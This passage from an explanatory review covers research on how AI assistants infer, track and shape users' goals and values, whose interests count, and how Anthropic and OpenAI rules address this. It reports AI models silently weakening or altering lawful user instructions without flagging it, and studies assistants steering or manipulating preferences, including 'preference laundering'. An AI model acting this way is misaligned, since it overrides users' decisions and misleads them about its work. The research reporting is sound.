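None of the four models asked a question unprompted. This is only weak evidence that they were unwilling to ask, because the instructions called for an immediate answer and nobody was there to reply to a question. In a second experiment, the researchers told three models to ask questions and had another language model answer as the person.

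The answers improved some results and worsened others. Gemma 4 identified the exact goal in 42% of the block puzzles, up from 13% without questions, but Qwen3.5's score on puzzles about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%. With slightly different wording in the instructions, Gemma improved on all five kinds of puzzle and Qwen on three. One likely reason for the losses is that the answers led models to infer goals that weren't there. With the first wording, Qwen included at least one false goal in 11% of its responses before the questions and 36% afterwards.

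The simulated person knew the whole goal and often just listed it, so some of the improvement came from copying what it said. It also sometimes made false statements. A real customer, by contrast, might not think to mention the credit card unless the chatbot asked how she wanted to pay. The study also used fairly small models that researchers can run themselves, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

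### Goals that change during a conversation

Even a goal that the assistant has understood may not stay the same. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) had tested models on requests that arrive in pieces over several messages. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, published in July, added changes of mind. Their simulated users do three things:

- *Reveal* a detail. A traveller who has asked for a lunch place near the Louvre adds that she is vegan.
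- *Revise* a detail. She asks for somewhere by the river instead.
- *Switch* to a related task. She asks the assistant to book a table.

By the end, the assistant has to remember that she is vegan, forget the Louvre and stop looking for more restaurants.

Tack and colleagues build these conversations backwards from problems with known answers. A language model splits each problem into a task and its conditions, and the complete problem becomes the user's final request. The model then invents wrong details for the user to correct, and adds earlier tasks that lead naturally to the last one. Because the conversation always ends with the original problem, the known answer can be used to grade the result, and no person or language model has to judge it.

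The main test has seven messages, with two changes of each kind. The table shows the percentage of problems solved from a single complete request, then the percentage solved when the request changed along the way.

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Research questions | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
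| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

GPT 5.5 lost 37 of 200 maths problems but only three of 50 software problems, and a loss that small could easily be chance. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero on software repair. Tack and colleagues explain that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly by searching files. The researchers had raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. The zeros therefore show that the agents worked inefficiently and are little evidence that they misunderstood the user.

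Switches caused the most difficulty. On school maths, GPT 5.5 solved 96% of problems after two reveals, 97% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. When asked to state the user's current goal after each message, GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time with two reveals but 82% with two switches.

Losing track of the goal was only part of the problem. In another test, the program restated the user's current goal in full with every message. This raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries with switches from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached from a single request. A written record of goals should therefore help, but the old messages can still distract the model. Starting a new conversation from the record might work better, although Tack and colleagues didn't test this.

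The users in these tests announce each change with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that", and by the last message they have stated every condition. The scores therefore measure how well models follow changes that people point out, but not whether an assistant would notice from a traveller's increasingly short replies that she has lost interest in museums.

### Values inferred from ordinary chats

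An assistant might need to ask fewer questions after chatting with someone for weeks. In *AI and My Values* (January 2026), Yun, Su and Wang had 20 people chat about their daily lives with a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4, typically for a few weeks. Participants wrote about 159 messages each on average. A language model then used each person's chats to predict their answers to a 57-question survey of values.

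The participants had filled in the same survey themselves. When they compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. The model's predictions agreed moderately with those answers, but the model overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Some participants complained that it gave too much weight to things they had happened to mention. Chats are an uneven record of what people care about, since someone may complain about her job every day and never mention her religion.

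Even so, 13 of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. A chart can impress people and still be less accurate than a survey, so people's confidence in an assistant's picture of them seems to be a poor test of its accuracy. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses an appearance of understanding to mislead people. The participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' own networks, so other groups may react differently.

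### What simulated users can show

Simulated users let researchers give every model the same request, with a known goal behind it, thousands of times. That makes them useful for comparing systems, but it is less clear how well the scores predict performance with real people.

The simulations probably overstate the benefit of asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one, and it also never gets tired of questions. Tests like theirs may also overstate how often an assistant needs to ask. When they compared their shortened reports with incomplete ones written by people, the real ones contained more error messages, code and steps for reproducing the problem, from which an agent can work out more than it can from a bare summary.

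Like the users in RegretBench, these simulated users start with a definite goal, even when the script later changes it. An assistant could therefore do well on the tests and still frustrate a traveller who has no answers yet, as CollabLLM did.

Simulations also tend to leave out what happens after the assistant guesses wrong. In Poelitz and colleagues' study, people accepted most of the AI's wrong moves because nothing in its messages gave them a reason to object. A simulated user scripted to correct every mistake would have hidden that problem.

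## Whether assistance changes what people want

Real people may come to want something because of what an assistant told or showed them, whereas a simulated user's goal changes only when the script changes it. If people's goals form while they work, the assistant is bound to play some part. Suppose a traveller enjoys an afternoon at a market she learned about from her assistant. Most people would call that good help, but they might object if the assistant had talked her out of the museum she came to see, even if she enjoyed the market just as much.

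### Opinions and values

In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

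*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether ordinary assistants, which aren't set up to argue for anything, still affect people's values. In the preregistered study, 200 US adults wrote advice on three dilemmas, such as whether somebody should take a better job in another city when their partner would rather stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

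After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers compared ratings for personal values, such as independence and success, with those for social values, such as caring for others and keeping to tradition. People who had talked with a chatbot shifted towards personal values by 0.31–0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37–0.51 standard deviations), relative to the group that only read. They mainly gave more weight to their own success, and didn't report caring much less about others. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared. A session typically took about half an hour, so the effect was brief.

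The discussions took about four minutes longer than the reading and could bring up considerations that the fixed text left out. The shift may come from longer thought or from these new considerations, rather than from any slant in the chatbots. It is still a concern for anyone who decides during the conversation, because they could buy a non-refundable ticket within ten minutes. How much people liked the chatbot also did not predict how far their values moved, so they can't rely on their impression of it as a warning.

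Some effects last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested chatbots that tried to make people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient, and found that the changes persisted for 14 days. The effects may have lasted longer because these chatbots pushed people in a particular direction. The two studies also measured different things, and people may keep a changed judgment of a particular act for longer than a slightly changed ranking of their values.

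### Requirements nobody asked for

An assistant can also shape a goal by filling in its details. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced this in 638 real conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The study used a language model to break each goal into small requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch, and to work out who had introduced or influenced each one.

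Users mostly shaped the overall goals themselves, with the AI contributing only 11–26%, depending on the type of task. But the AI introduced a larger share of the specific requirements: 33% in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. In a sample of the requirements that users stated themselves, 60% were reactions to something the AI had produced. For example, a traveller who sees a long walk in her draft plan may ask for a taxi, though she had no view about taxis before.

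Vague requests leave more for the AI to decide. In simulations, the share of requirements added by the assistant rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave only general hints. The results didn't get better or worse as the number of requirements grew, so these additions are hard to justify as a way to improve quality.

The logs don't record whether users noticed the additions. Kim and colleagues had ten people plan trips with an AI and then look at an analysis of who had contributed what. Nine said that it revealed something they had missed. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The paper's abstract reports that people's views of the contributions shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale after they saw the analysis, but that figure refers to who had done the work, for which people had given themselves too much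 credit. Their average ratings of who had shaped the goals moved by less than half a point, because some people revised them upwards and others downwards.

These additions matter when the traveller would have chosen differently. For example, the assistant may have assumed that a good day starts at eight in the morning, when she might have chosen another time.

### Taking advice, and taking on goals

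People often act on what chatbots suggest. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. More than 60% followed advice even when the stakes were high.

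Following advice did not leave people better off than the control group. Those who had discussed personal matters felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, and well-being did not differ at the follow-up. An assistant that treats accepted suggestions as success could therefore be mistaken. But the study relied on people's own reports of what they did, and it doesn't show that the advice changed what they wanted. Somebody who follows a tip about sleep probably wanted to sleep better already. People also reject some advice. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes and colleagues found that people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when it came with a bad justification.

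It may be harder to adopt a whole goal than a piece of advice. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 470 US adults wrote about the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals, while the others had to retype, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections. Two weeks later, 332 of the participants reported what they had done.

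| | Wrote their own goals | Received AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals, from 1 to 5 | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals were theirs, from 1 to 7 | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment, from 1 to 7 | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "Reflects what I truly want", from 1 to 7 | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on at least two of the three goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The AI's goals were better in quality, meaning how specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound they were, but people did less to achieve them. People with little confidence in their abilities felt the greatest loss of ownership, and they may be the most likely to ask for help.

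Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to who wrote the goals, since everyone had answered the same questions about their year. But those questions deliberately avoided goals, so GPT-5.2 had to guess what people wanted to do, while people who wrote their own goals could choose something they already meant to do. The AI's goals may have failed partly because they were the wrong ones. A fairer test would have the AI reword goals that people had already chosen. The experiment also did not test the more common case in which a person and an AI write a goal together. Chi and colleagues cite a study by Schimpf and colleagues in which chatbots helped people write better goals but did not make people more committed to them.

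Even so, the result adds to the earlier thought experiment about the coffee shop. Correctly predicting what somebody would come to want isn't enough if that person has to carry out the goal. Whether the plan feels like her own may decide whether the traveller gets up at six to catch a train, though it matters less if she only has to sit on a tour bus.

### When the assistant can change the reward function

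In an assistance game, the person's goal, θ, stays the same however the assistant behaves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, each action can change both the state of the world and the person's preferences, with probability

*P*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*),

where *s* is the state, *a* is the assistant's action, and *s*′ and θ′ are the state and preferences that follow. Each θ comes with its own reward function. The same afternoon may therefore get two different scores, one from the person as she was and another from the person she became.

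Suppose that a museum lover is planning a three-day trip. If the assistant persuades her to spend a day shopping, she will prefer shopping from then on. The scores for a single day, made up for this example, are:

| | By her museum-loving preferences | By her shopping-loving preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Museums | 6 | 2 |
| Shopping | 1 | 9 |
| A day without the assistant | 5 | 5 |

If her preferences stay as they are, she gets 6 points of satisfaction from each day of museums. If the assistant steers her towards shopping, she can get 9 from each day of shopping. Steering her would be a serious mistake by her initial preferences, under which three days of museums are worth 18 and three days of shopping only 3. But by the preferences she would end up with, the shopping trip is worth 27, which is more than the 18 she would give the museum trip if nobody had changed her mind.

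Even if each day is judged by the preferences she has on that day, which might seem fairer, the shopping trip scores 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, still more than 18. The assistant gains by displeasing her on the first day in order to change her. It would not gain on a two-day trip, since 1 + 9 is less than 12. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of problems. If a person would be more satisfied on average after a change in preferences, an assistant that maximises total satisfaction, judged each day by that day's preferences, will bring the change about if it plans far enough ahead.

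They compare eight rules for deciding whose verdict counts. The table applies them to the trip, assuming her tastes would not change without the assistant.

| Rule | What the assistant does | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Use her initial preferences | Museums | Holds her to them even if she changes her mind by herself |
| Use her preferences on each day | Shopping | Rewards changing her, if the trip is long enough |
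| Use her final preferences | Shopping | Approves any steering that works |
| Consider only today | Museums | Can't plan ahead, and still allows steering that pleases her at once |
| Use the preferences she would have had without the assistant | Museums | Gives up on helping her develop better ones |
| Use her preferences on each day, but never alter how they develop | Museums | May rule out nearly all help |
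| Use one set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Act only if every set of preferences finds the result at least as good as no help | Nothing | Often leads to doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues suggest the last rule themselves. In this example it rules out both trips, because the museum lover would rather have no assistant than go shopping, and the shopper would rather have no assistant than visit museums. It also rules out every mixture of the two trips.

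Her initial preferences may not last even if the assistant follows them. After five museums in a row, she may never want to see another, but an assistant that follows this rule would take her to a sixth. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of a man who most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

They argue that existing systems follow some of these rules, though nobody chose them. Recommender systems that count clicks roughly follow the rule that uses each day's preferences. Chatbots trained on people's ratings roughly follow the rule that uses final preferences, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. That would help explain why chatbots flatter people. The comparison depends on simplifications, but it gives developers a reason to check what their ratings reward.

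The scores alone aren't enough to judge whether the steering is wrong. If the assistant had introduced the museum lover to street food, many people would approve, even with the same scores. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story can reverse people's intuitions even though the mathematics stays the same. They find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

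### Constructive Alignment

Since an assistant will influence people anyway, perhaps it should follow rules about how. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose five limits on an assistant that tries to improve someone's life:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not set her short-term wants against her longer-term commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: she should still approve of what happened when she looks back.
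- *Bounded influence*: it should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Several limits work better together than one rule alone. For example, the traveller who has become a keen shopper would approve of her trip in hindsight, so reflective endorsement wouldn't protect her, but bounded influence might.

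That limit works like a budget. Suppose the traveller divides 100 points between museums and shopping each day. She would give museums 80 points every day without the assistant, but with it she gives them 70, then 60, then 50. The gaps of 10, 20 and 30 add up to 60, so the assistant exceeds a budget of 45 on the third day.

However, the formula adds up the gap on every day, so a single lasting change keeps using up the budget. If she discovers on the first day that she likes markets, and stays at 70 from then on, she will have used 50 points after five days, although nothing has changed since the first. Over a long enough period, any lasting change exceeds the budget, even a welcome one. Counting only the change from one day to the next would avoid this problem.

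Deciding who sets the limits is harder. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget and the baseline for comparison, which might be no assistant or, in education, a human tutor. They also think that some preferences may need changing, such as those that come from addiction or discrimination. In practice, the developer usually fills in these details, and so gets a say in what people should want. A company that earns commission from shops could set a large budget for influence towards shopping. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes one form of this, "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to be serving those wishes.

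Kanwal and Tran reply that any design involves these choices, and that their framework at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the limits down, but outsiders can object to the limits only if the developer publishes them.

### Information, persuasion and manipulation

The same change of mind can be acceptable or not depending on how it came about. If the assistant tells the traveller the museum closes at noon, it is informing her. She changes her plan, but she cares about the same things as before. If the assistant argues that she would learn more about the city from a market, it is trying to persuade her. If it falsely says the museum is nearly sold out, or puts the market first because of a commission it hasn't mentioned, it is manipulating her.

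*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes revealing facts that fit what someone already values from changing what they value. Changing someone's values isn't always worse, since an honest argument for markets may do that, while a false claim about tickets exploits values they already have.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". Rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that people really endorse their new beliefs. The report adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. A useful rough test is whether the influence would still work if she knew about it. The argument for the market probably would, but influence that relied on hiding the commission might not.

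The shift that Rahman and colleagues found doesn't fit persuasion or manipulation very well, because the chatbots had no instruction to favour personal values and participants apparently didn't notice the change. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to judge influence like this when no identifiable human intention explains it. One answer is to stop looking for an intention and hold developers responsible for effects they could have measured.

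A test that tries to prevent manipulation can also discourage honest disagreement. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) takes points off an assistant that pressures users to give up a stated value, which seems right. It also counts unsolicited counterarguments as a subtle way to steer people, but a traveller who says she only cares about famous paintings might be glad to hear, once, why someone with her tastes would enjoy the sculpture garden. *Who's in Charge?* puts more weight on how the user responds, classifying confident moral verdicts as a distortion when the user adopts them uncritically. By that standard, the same statement may be a problem only for some users.

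### Do the safeguards work?

Offering varied options can reduce steering and keep people from fixating on an early draft, but an assistant can present both sides and still spend more time on one. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues studied made no recommendations, yet people's values still shifted. Asking a second company's assistant may not help much, because all three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction.

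Another proposal is to mark what came from the AI. A general warning seems too weak. Luettgau and colleagues told participants that their advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution, but three quarters followed it anyway. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings did not reduce the influence of a biased writing assistant. Marks on individual requirements, like those in the goal layer, look more promising because they identify something the user can delete. Kim and colleagues' participants noticed more with such marks, though the study didn't test whether they would have changed their plans. But if people work less hard for goals that don't feel like theirs, labeling a goal as AI-written may weaken their motivation further.

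It may be better for the user to write first. Chi and colleagues recommend that the assistant start from the user's draft, suggest revisions, and ask whether the result feels like the user's goal, but they haven't tested this. A first draft would also record what the user wanted before the assistant said anything, so she could see later how much her goal had changed.

Asking people again later guards against short-lived influence. If the traveller waits until the next morning to confirm an expensive booking, an effect like the one Rahman and colleagues measured should have worn off. The same check would miss lasting influence, because someone the assistant has turned into a shopper will sincerely say that she is happy. Researchers could detect lasting influence with the comparison suggested earlier, in which similar people see different options, if they followed those people for a few weeks.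 This would not show whether a particular traveller had reason to object.

She could also say in advance which changes she would welcome. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express such wishes, but people can easily state them. A traveller might tell her assistant that she would be glad to have her mind changed about food, but ask it not to talk her out of visiting the Louvre.

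## Whose goals count among developers, designers, end users and others affected

A traveller can set such terms because she will take the trip herself. An architect who asks an assistant for a cheaper school entrance may never use it. Suppose her design has steps with a ramp beside them, and the assistant works out that moving the ramp to the kitchen door would save €30,000 and is allowed under local building rules. Pupils who use wheelchairs would then have to go round the back every morning while their friends went in at the front.

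The architect is the user and the designer, and the pupils are end users. The assistant's developer also has a say, because it chose rules that the model is trained to follow, such as warning users about harm to other people. The assistant could learn more about what the architect wants by making better inferences or asking better questions, but that wouldn't determine how much her wishes should count against the pupils' needs.

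### The architect, the pupils or the role

The simplest answer is to serve the architect. She knows the site, the client and the budget, while the assistant may have seen only a drawing and a request. She is also responsible for the design. An assistant that overruled her for the pupils' sake would be guessing what they want, and it might not know that the €30,000 would pay for a lift to the library.

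But giving the user control can harm people who have none. Suppose four pupils each lose three minutes on the way in and three on the way out, 190 days a year. Together they lose 76 hours a year, or 1,520 hours over 20 years, so the school's €30,000 saving comes to about €20 for each hour lost. An assistant that scores designs only by building cost would ignore those hours. Even a score that included them would leave out what it is like to arrive separately from everyone else.

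Defenders of user control can reply that building rules already protect third parties, and more predictably than an assistant's opinions would. That is a good reply if the architect asks for an entrance with no ramp, which would be illegal in many places, but it doesn't help with the kitchen door, which is legal.

The assistant could instead count the pupils' interests alongside the architect's, much as the assistant in the grid experiments maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's control. But it would have to guess those interests, and the pupils may disagree, possibly in a voting cycle. It is also hard to decide who else to include. Parents with prams, the caretaker who clears the snow, taxpayers and children who will start at the school in 15 years all have a stake. Whoever chooses which people to count, and how much weight to give each of them, determines much of the outcome.

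*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues for a third answer, that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role. On this view, a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant, which is different from satisfying one person's preferences or following all human norms at once.

A good junior architect would draw the cheaper entrance and point out how it would affect pupils in wheelchairs. She might also suggest replacing the steps and the ramp with a single path that everyone can use. At a slope of 1 in 20, the path would be 12 metres long and would not need a ramp's handrails, because US standards don't count a slope that gentle as a ramp. She would raise all this even if her boss had shown no interest in accessibility, because it is part of doing the job well.

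Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that when people rate replies to help developers train chatbots, they mostly judge which reply is better for an assistant to give in that context. Their ratings are then evidence of a standard for assistants, but little evidence of what the raters want for themselves. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, collecting more ratings won't reveal what this architect or these pupils want, though it may teach a model what people expect of an assistant.

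The role answer fits the school entrance best of the three, because it lets the architect decide but makes sure she hears about the pupils. It helps less when people disagree about the role. One architect may expect her assistant to raise a concern once and then drop it, while another may want it to refuse to draw a separate entrance.

### Finding out what absent people need

A good assistant can mention the pupils, but it still may not know what they need. Designers have methods for finding out. Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing *value-sensitive design* in the 1990s as a way to take account of human values throughout a design process. It combines three kinds of investigation:

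- A *conceptual* investigation asks who the design affects, which of their values are at stake and where those values conflict. For the entrance, these might include independence, safety, cost and being treated like everyone else.
- An *empirical* investigation studies the people themselves, through interviews, surveys or observation. The architect might follow a pupil from the bus to the classroom and find that the heavy door is a bigger problem than the slope.
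- A *technical* investigation examines how features of the design help or hinder those values. An automatic door would let the pupil enter alone, but it would be useless on days when it was broken.

Designers move back and forth between the three, because what they learn from one often changes the others. The method also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the design, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. In one of Friedman's studies, workers in windowless offices received large screens showing a live view of a public plaza. The camera also filmed everyone who walked across the plaza, so the researchers questioned passers-by as well. They found that women were more often concerned about being filmed than men were, which they would have missed if they had asked only the office workers.

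A language model could help with the conceptual part by listing groups that the architect has overlooked. It is a poor substitute for the empirical part, because a model asked to play a pupil in a wheelchair will produce plausible complaints that aren't based on experience of using the building.

*Participatory design* includes the people affected in the design work, whereas value-sensitive design doesn't require the people studied to have any power over the result. Participatory design grew out of projects in Scandinavia in the 1970s, in which researchers worked with trade unions whose members faced new computer systems at work. In a later project, newspaper typographers used mock-ups to try out page-layout systems before the real ones existed. Pupils could do something similar by chalking the entrance at full size in the playground and trying to turn a wheelchair in it. An assistant could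 then convert their changes into drawings and costs while they were still there to react.

### WeBuildAI: letting models vote

Nobody can attend a meeting for every decision that an automated system makes. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked on this problem with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers collect spare food and take it to organisations that can use it. Each time a donation comes in, somebody has to decide where it goes. Sending it to the nearest organisation saves the volunteer a long drive, but one further away may serve poorer people.

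Lee and colleagues had donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's own staff build the rule for these decisions:

1. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation.
2. A program learned a model of the participant's priorities from these choices. Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each feature.
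3. They looked at how the two models behaved and picked the one that represented them better.
4. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients.
5. A points system called the *Borda count* combines the rankings, and the organisations with the most points become the recommendations.

With three possible recipients, the points work as they did for Nora, Tom and Iris: two for a first place and one for a second. The groups can also have different weights. Suppose that a bakery offers 40 loaves, and that the models within each group agree:

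| Group | First | Second | Third | Made-up weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Shelter | School | Church | 40% |
| Recipient organisations | Shelter | School | Church | 30% |
| Volunteers | Church | School | Shelter | 20% |
| Donors | School | Church | Shelter | 10% |

The shelter wins with 1.4 points, against 1.1 for the school and 0.5 for the church. If all four groups had equal weight, the school would win with 1.25 points and the shelter would have 1. The groups' priorities are the same in both cases, so only the change in weights affects who gets the bread. Lee and colleagues also asked participants about the weights, and the participants generally wanted the staff to have the most influence and the donors the least.

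*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved the fairness of the process. It also reports that the resulting algorithm distributed donations better, and that building it exposed inconsistencies in the staff's past decisions. The participants' confidence is stronger evidence than usual because they had seen how their models behaved and chosen between two versions, whereas most users of Habermolt never corrected what their agents wrote. But people may also trust a model because they put work into it. The people who eat the food were not one of the four groups, so the algorithm depended on others to represent them.

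Even a small project of this kind takes many hours of work, and a school could argue that the money would be better spent on the ramp. One reply is that the effort can be spread over many decisions, since a participant's model can keep voting when that person isn't there. This works for recurring decisions such as food deliveries, but less well for an entrance that the school builds once. Such models can also go out of date, so participants would need to check them from time to time. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects*, researchers are exploring how to extend the framework to more places while still reflecting local interests.

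Consultation can also be for show. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban policy, ranked forms of public participation by how much power they gave citizens. She classed consultation as tokenism when people could speak but had no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. If the architect has already ordered the steps, a meeting with pupils only makes the decision look fairer. The architect can avoid this by asking early, telling pupils which parts are still open and reporting what changed because of them. A veto over a separate entrance would give pupils more power. An assistant can record what they ask for, but the school has to grant them that power.

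### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

The architect's assistant will probably run on a model whose developer has published rules for cases like hers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It uses the word *principals* for those whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude (operators), and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though users have some protections that operators cannot remove. If a building-supplies company offers the assistant and tells it to discuss only the company's products, Claude should normally comply, because the instruction has a plausible business reason.

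The pupils are not principals. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the interests and wellbeing of people who aren't its principals, without representing them. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side while working for the side it represents.

Askell and Carlsmith, the constitution's main authors, list five things for Claude to attend to when it helps someone. Applied to the architect, they might look like this:

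- *Immediate desires*: she wants a cheaper entrance. Claude should read this "neither too literally nor too liberally", so it shouldn't just remove the door or redesign the school.
- *Final goals*: she wants a building that opens on time and works for the people in it.
- *Background desiderata*, or standards she wouldn't think to mention: the entrance should meet building rules and match the other drawings.
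- *Autonomy*: the design is her decision. Claude can express a concern but should respect her choice.
- *Wellbeing*: if she says she will lose her job over the budget, Claude might consider whether to respond to that too.

Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request and ask when it is truly ambiguous. The word "cheaper" might be ambiguous, for example, because a lift could cost less to install than a long ramp but more to maintain. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants and against asking more questions than a simple task needs.

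OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for handling conflicts, in which every policy and instruction has a level of authority and the model gives priority to the higher level. OpenAI's firmest rules are at the top, followed by instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from users. Many of OpenAI's other policies are defaults that users can change.

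Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on unstated goals that warns against both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model, should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences and raise them where appropriate, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. Similarly, in the coffee shop example, a correct prediction was no substitute for the person's own exploring. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should seek clarification as needed and check with the user when she might not endorse her request on reflection.

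| | Anthropic's rules for Claude | OpenAI's rules for GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated goals | Infer deeper aims and unspoken standards, within reason | Use context and past conversations to understand intent |
| When to ask | When a request is truly ambiguous | When a request is unclear, or the user might regret it on reflection |
| If the model disagrees with a legitimate choice | Express the concern, then respect the choice | Raise the consequences, then leave the decision to the user |
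| People outside the conversation | Consider their interests without representing them | Attend to their circumstances and limit harm |

*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that "care", one of the five values, includes attending to those affected and following professional norms, which resembles a role standard. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI lets users override its principle on controlling and communicating side effects. If the effect on pupils counts as a side effect, the architect could tell GPT to stop bringing it up.

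Under either set of rules, the model would probably mention the pupils and then draw the kitchen-door ramp if the architect insisted. Nothing in these passages requires the architect to consult the pupils.

Both companies acknowledge that models don't always behave as their developers intend. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as writing an HR policy or drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. AlShikh counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change.

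| Model | Silently changed the instructions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of all 13 models other than Claude | 5.8% |

The rates for Claude were highest in law, human resources, healthcare and finance, where a document often affects people other than the user, so some changes may have been attempts to protect those people. But Askell and Carlsmith list giving someone a watered-down version of a task without saying so among the things Claude should avoid. If the architect asks for a drawing of the kitchen-door ramp and is given a slightly different one, she may not find out until the builders notice. Giving her the drawing she asked for with a note beside it would also help the pupils more, because she could take the note to the school. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes made by Claude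 models, the model admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment.

### Whose values prevail over a long conversation

An architect may spend hours with an assistant, and a rule that shapes its first reply may have lost its effect by the tenth. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model vs. User*, using ten-turn conversations in which another language model played the user. In some conversations, the simulated user pressed for one value while the researchers steered the assistant towards the opposite one. The study paired independence with security, and concern for others with personal power. The second pair is close to the architect's case, since its scenarios set another person's interests against the user's own.

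The researchers steered the assistants in four ways. Two used written instructions, given once or repeated when the assistant drifted. The other two changed the numbers inside the model as it wrote, by a fixed or varying amount. The researchers measured the result with a simple program that estimated which value the model was expressing from its internal activity.

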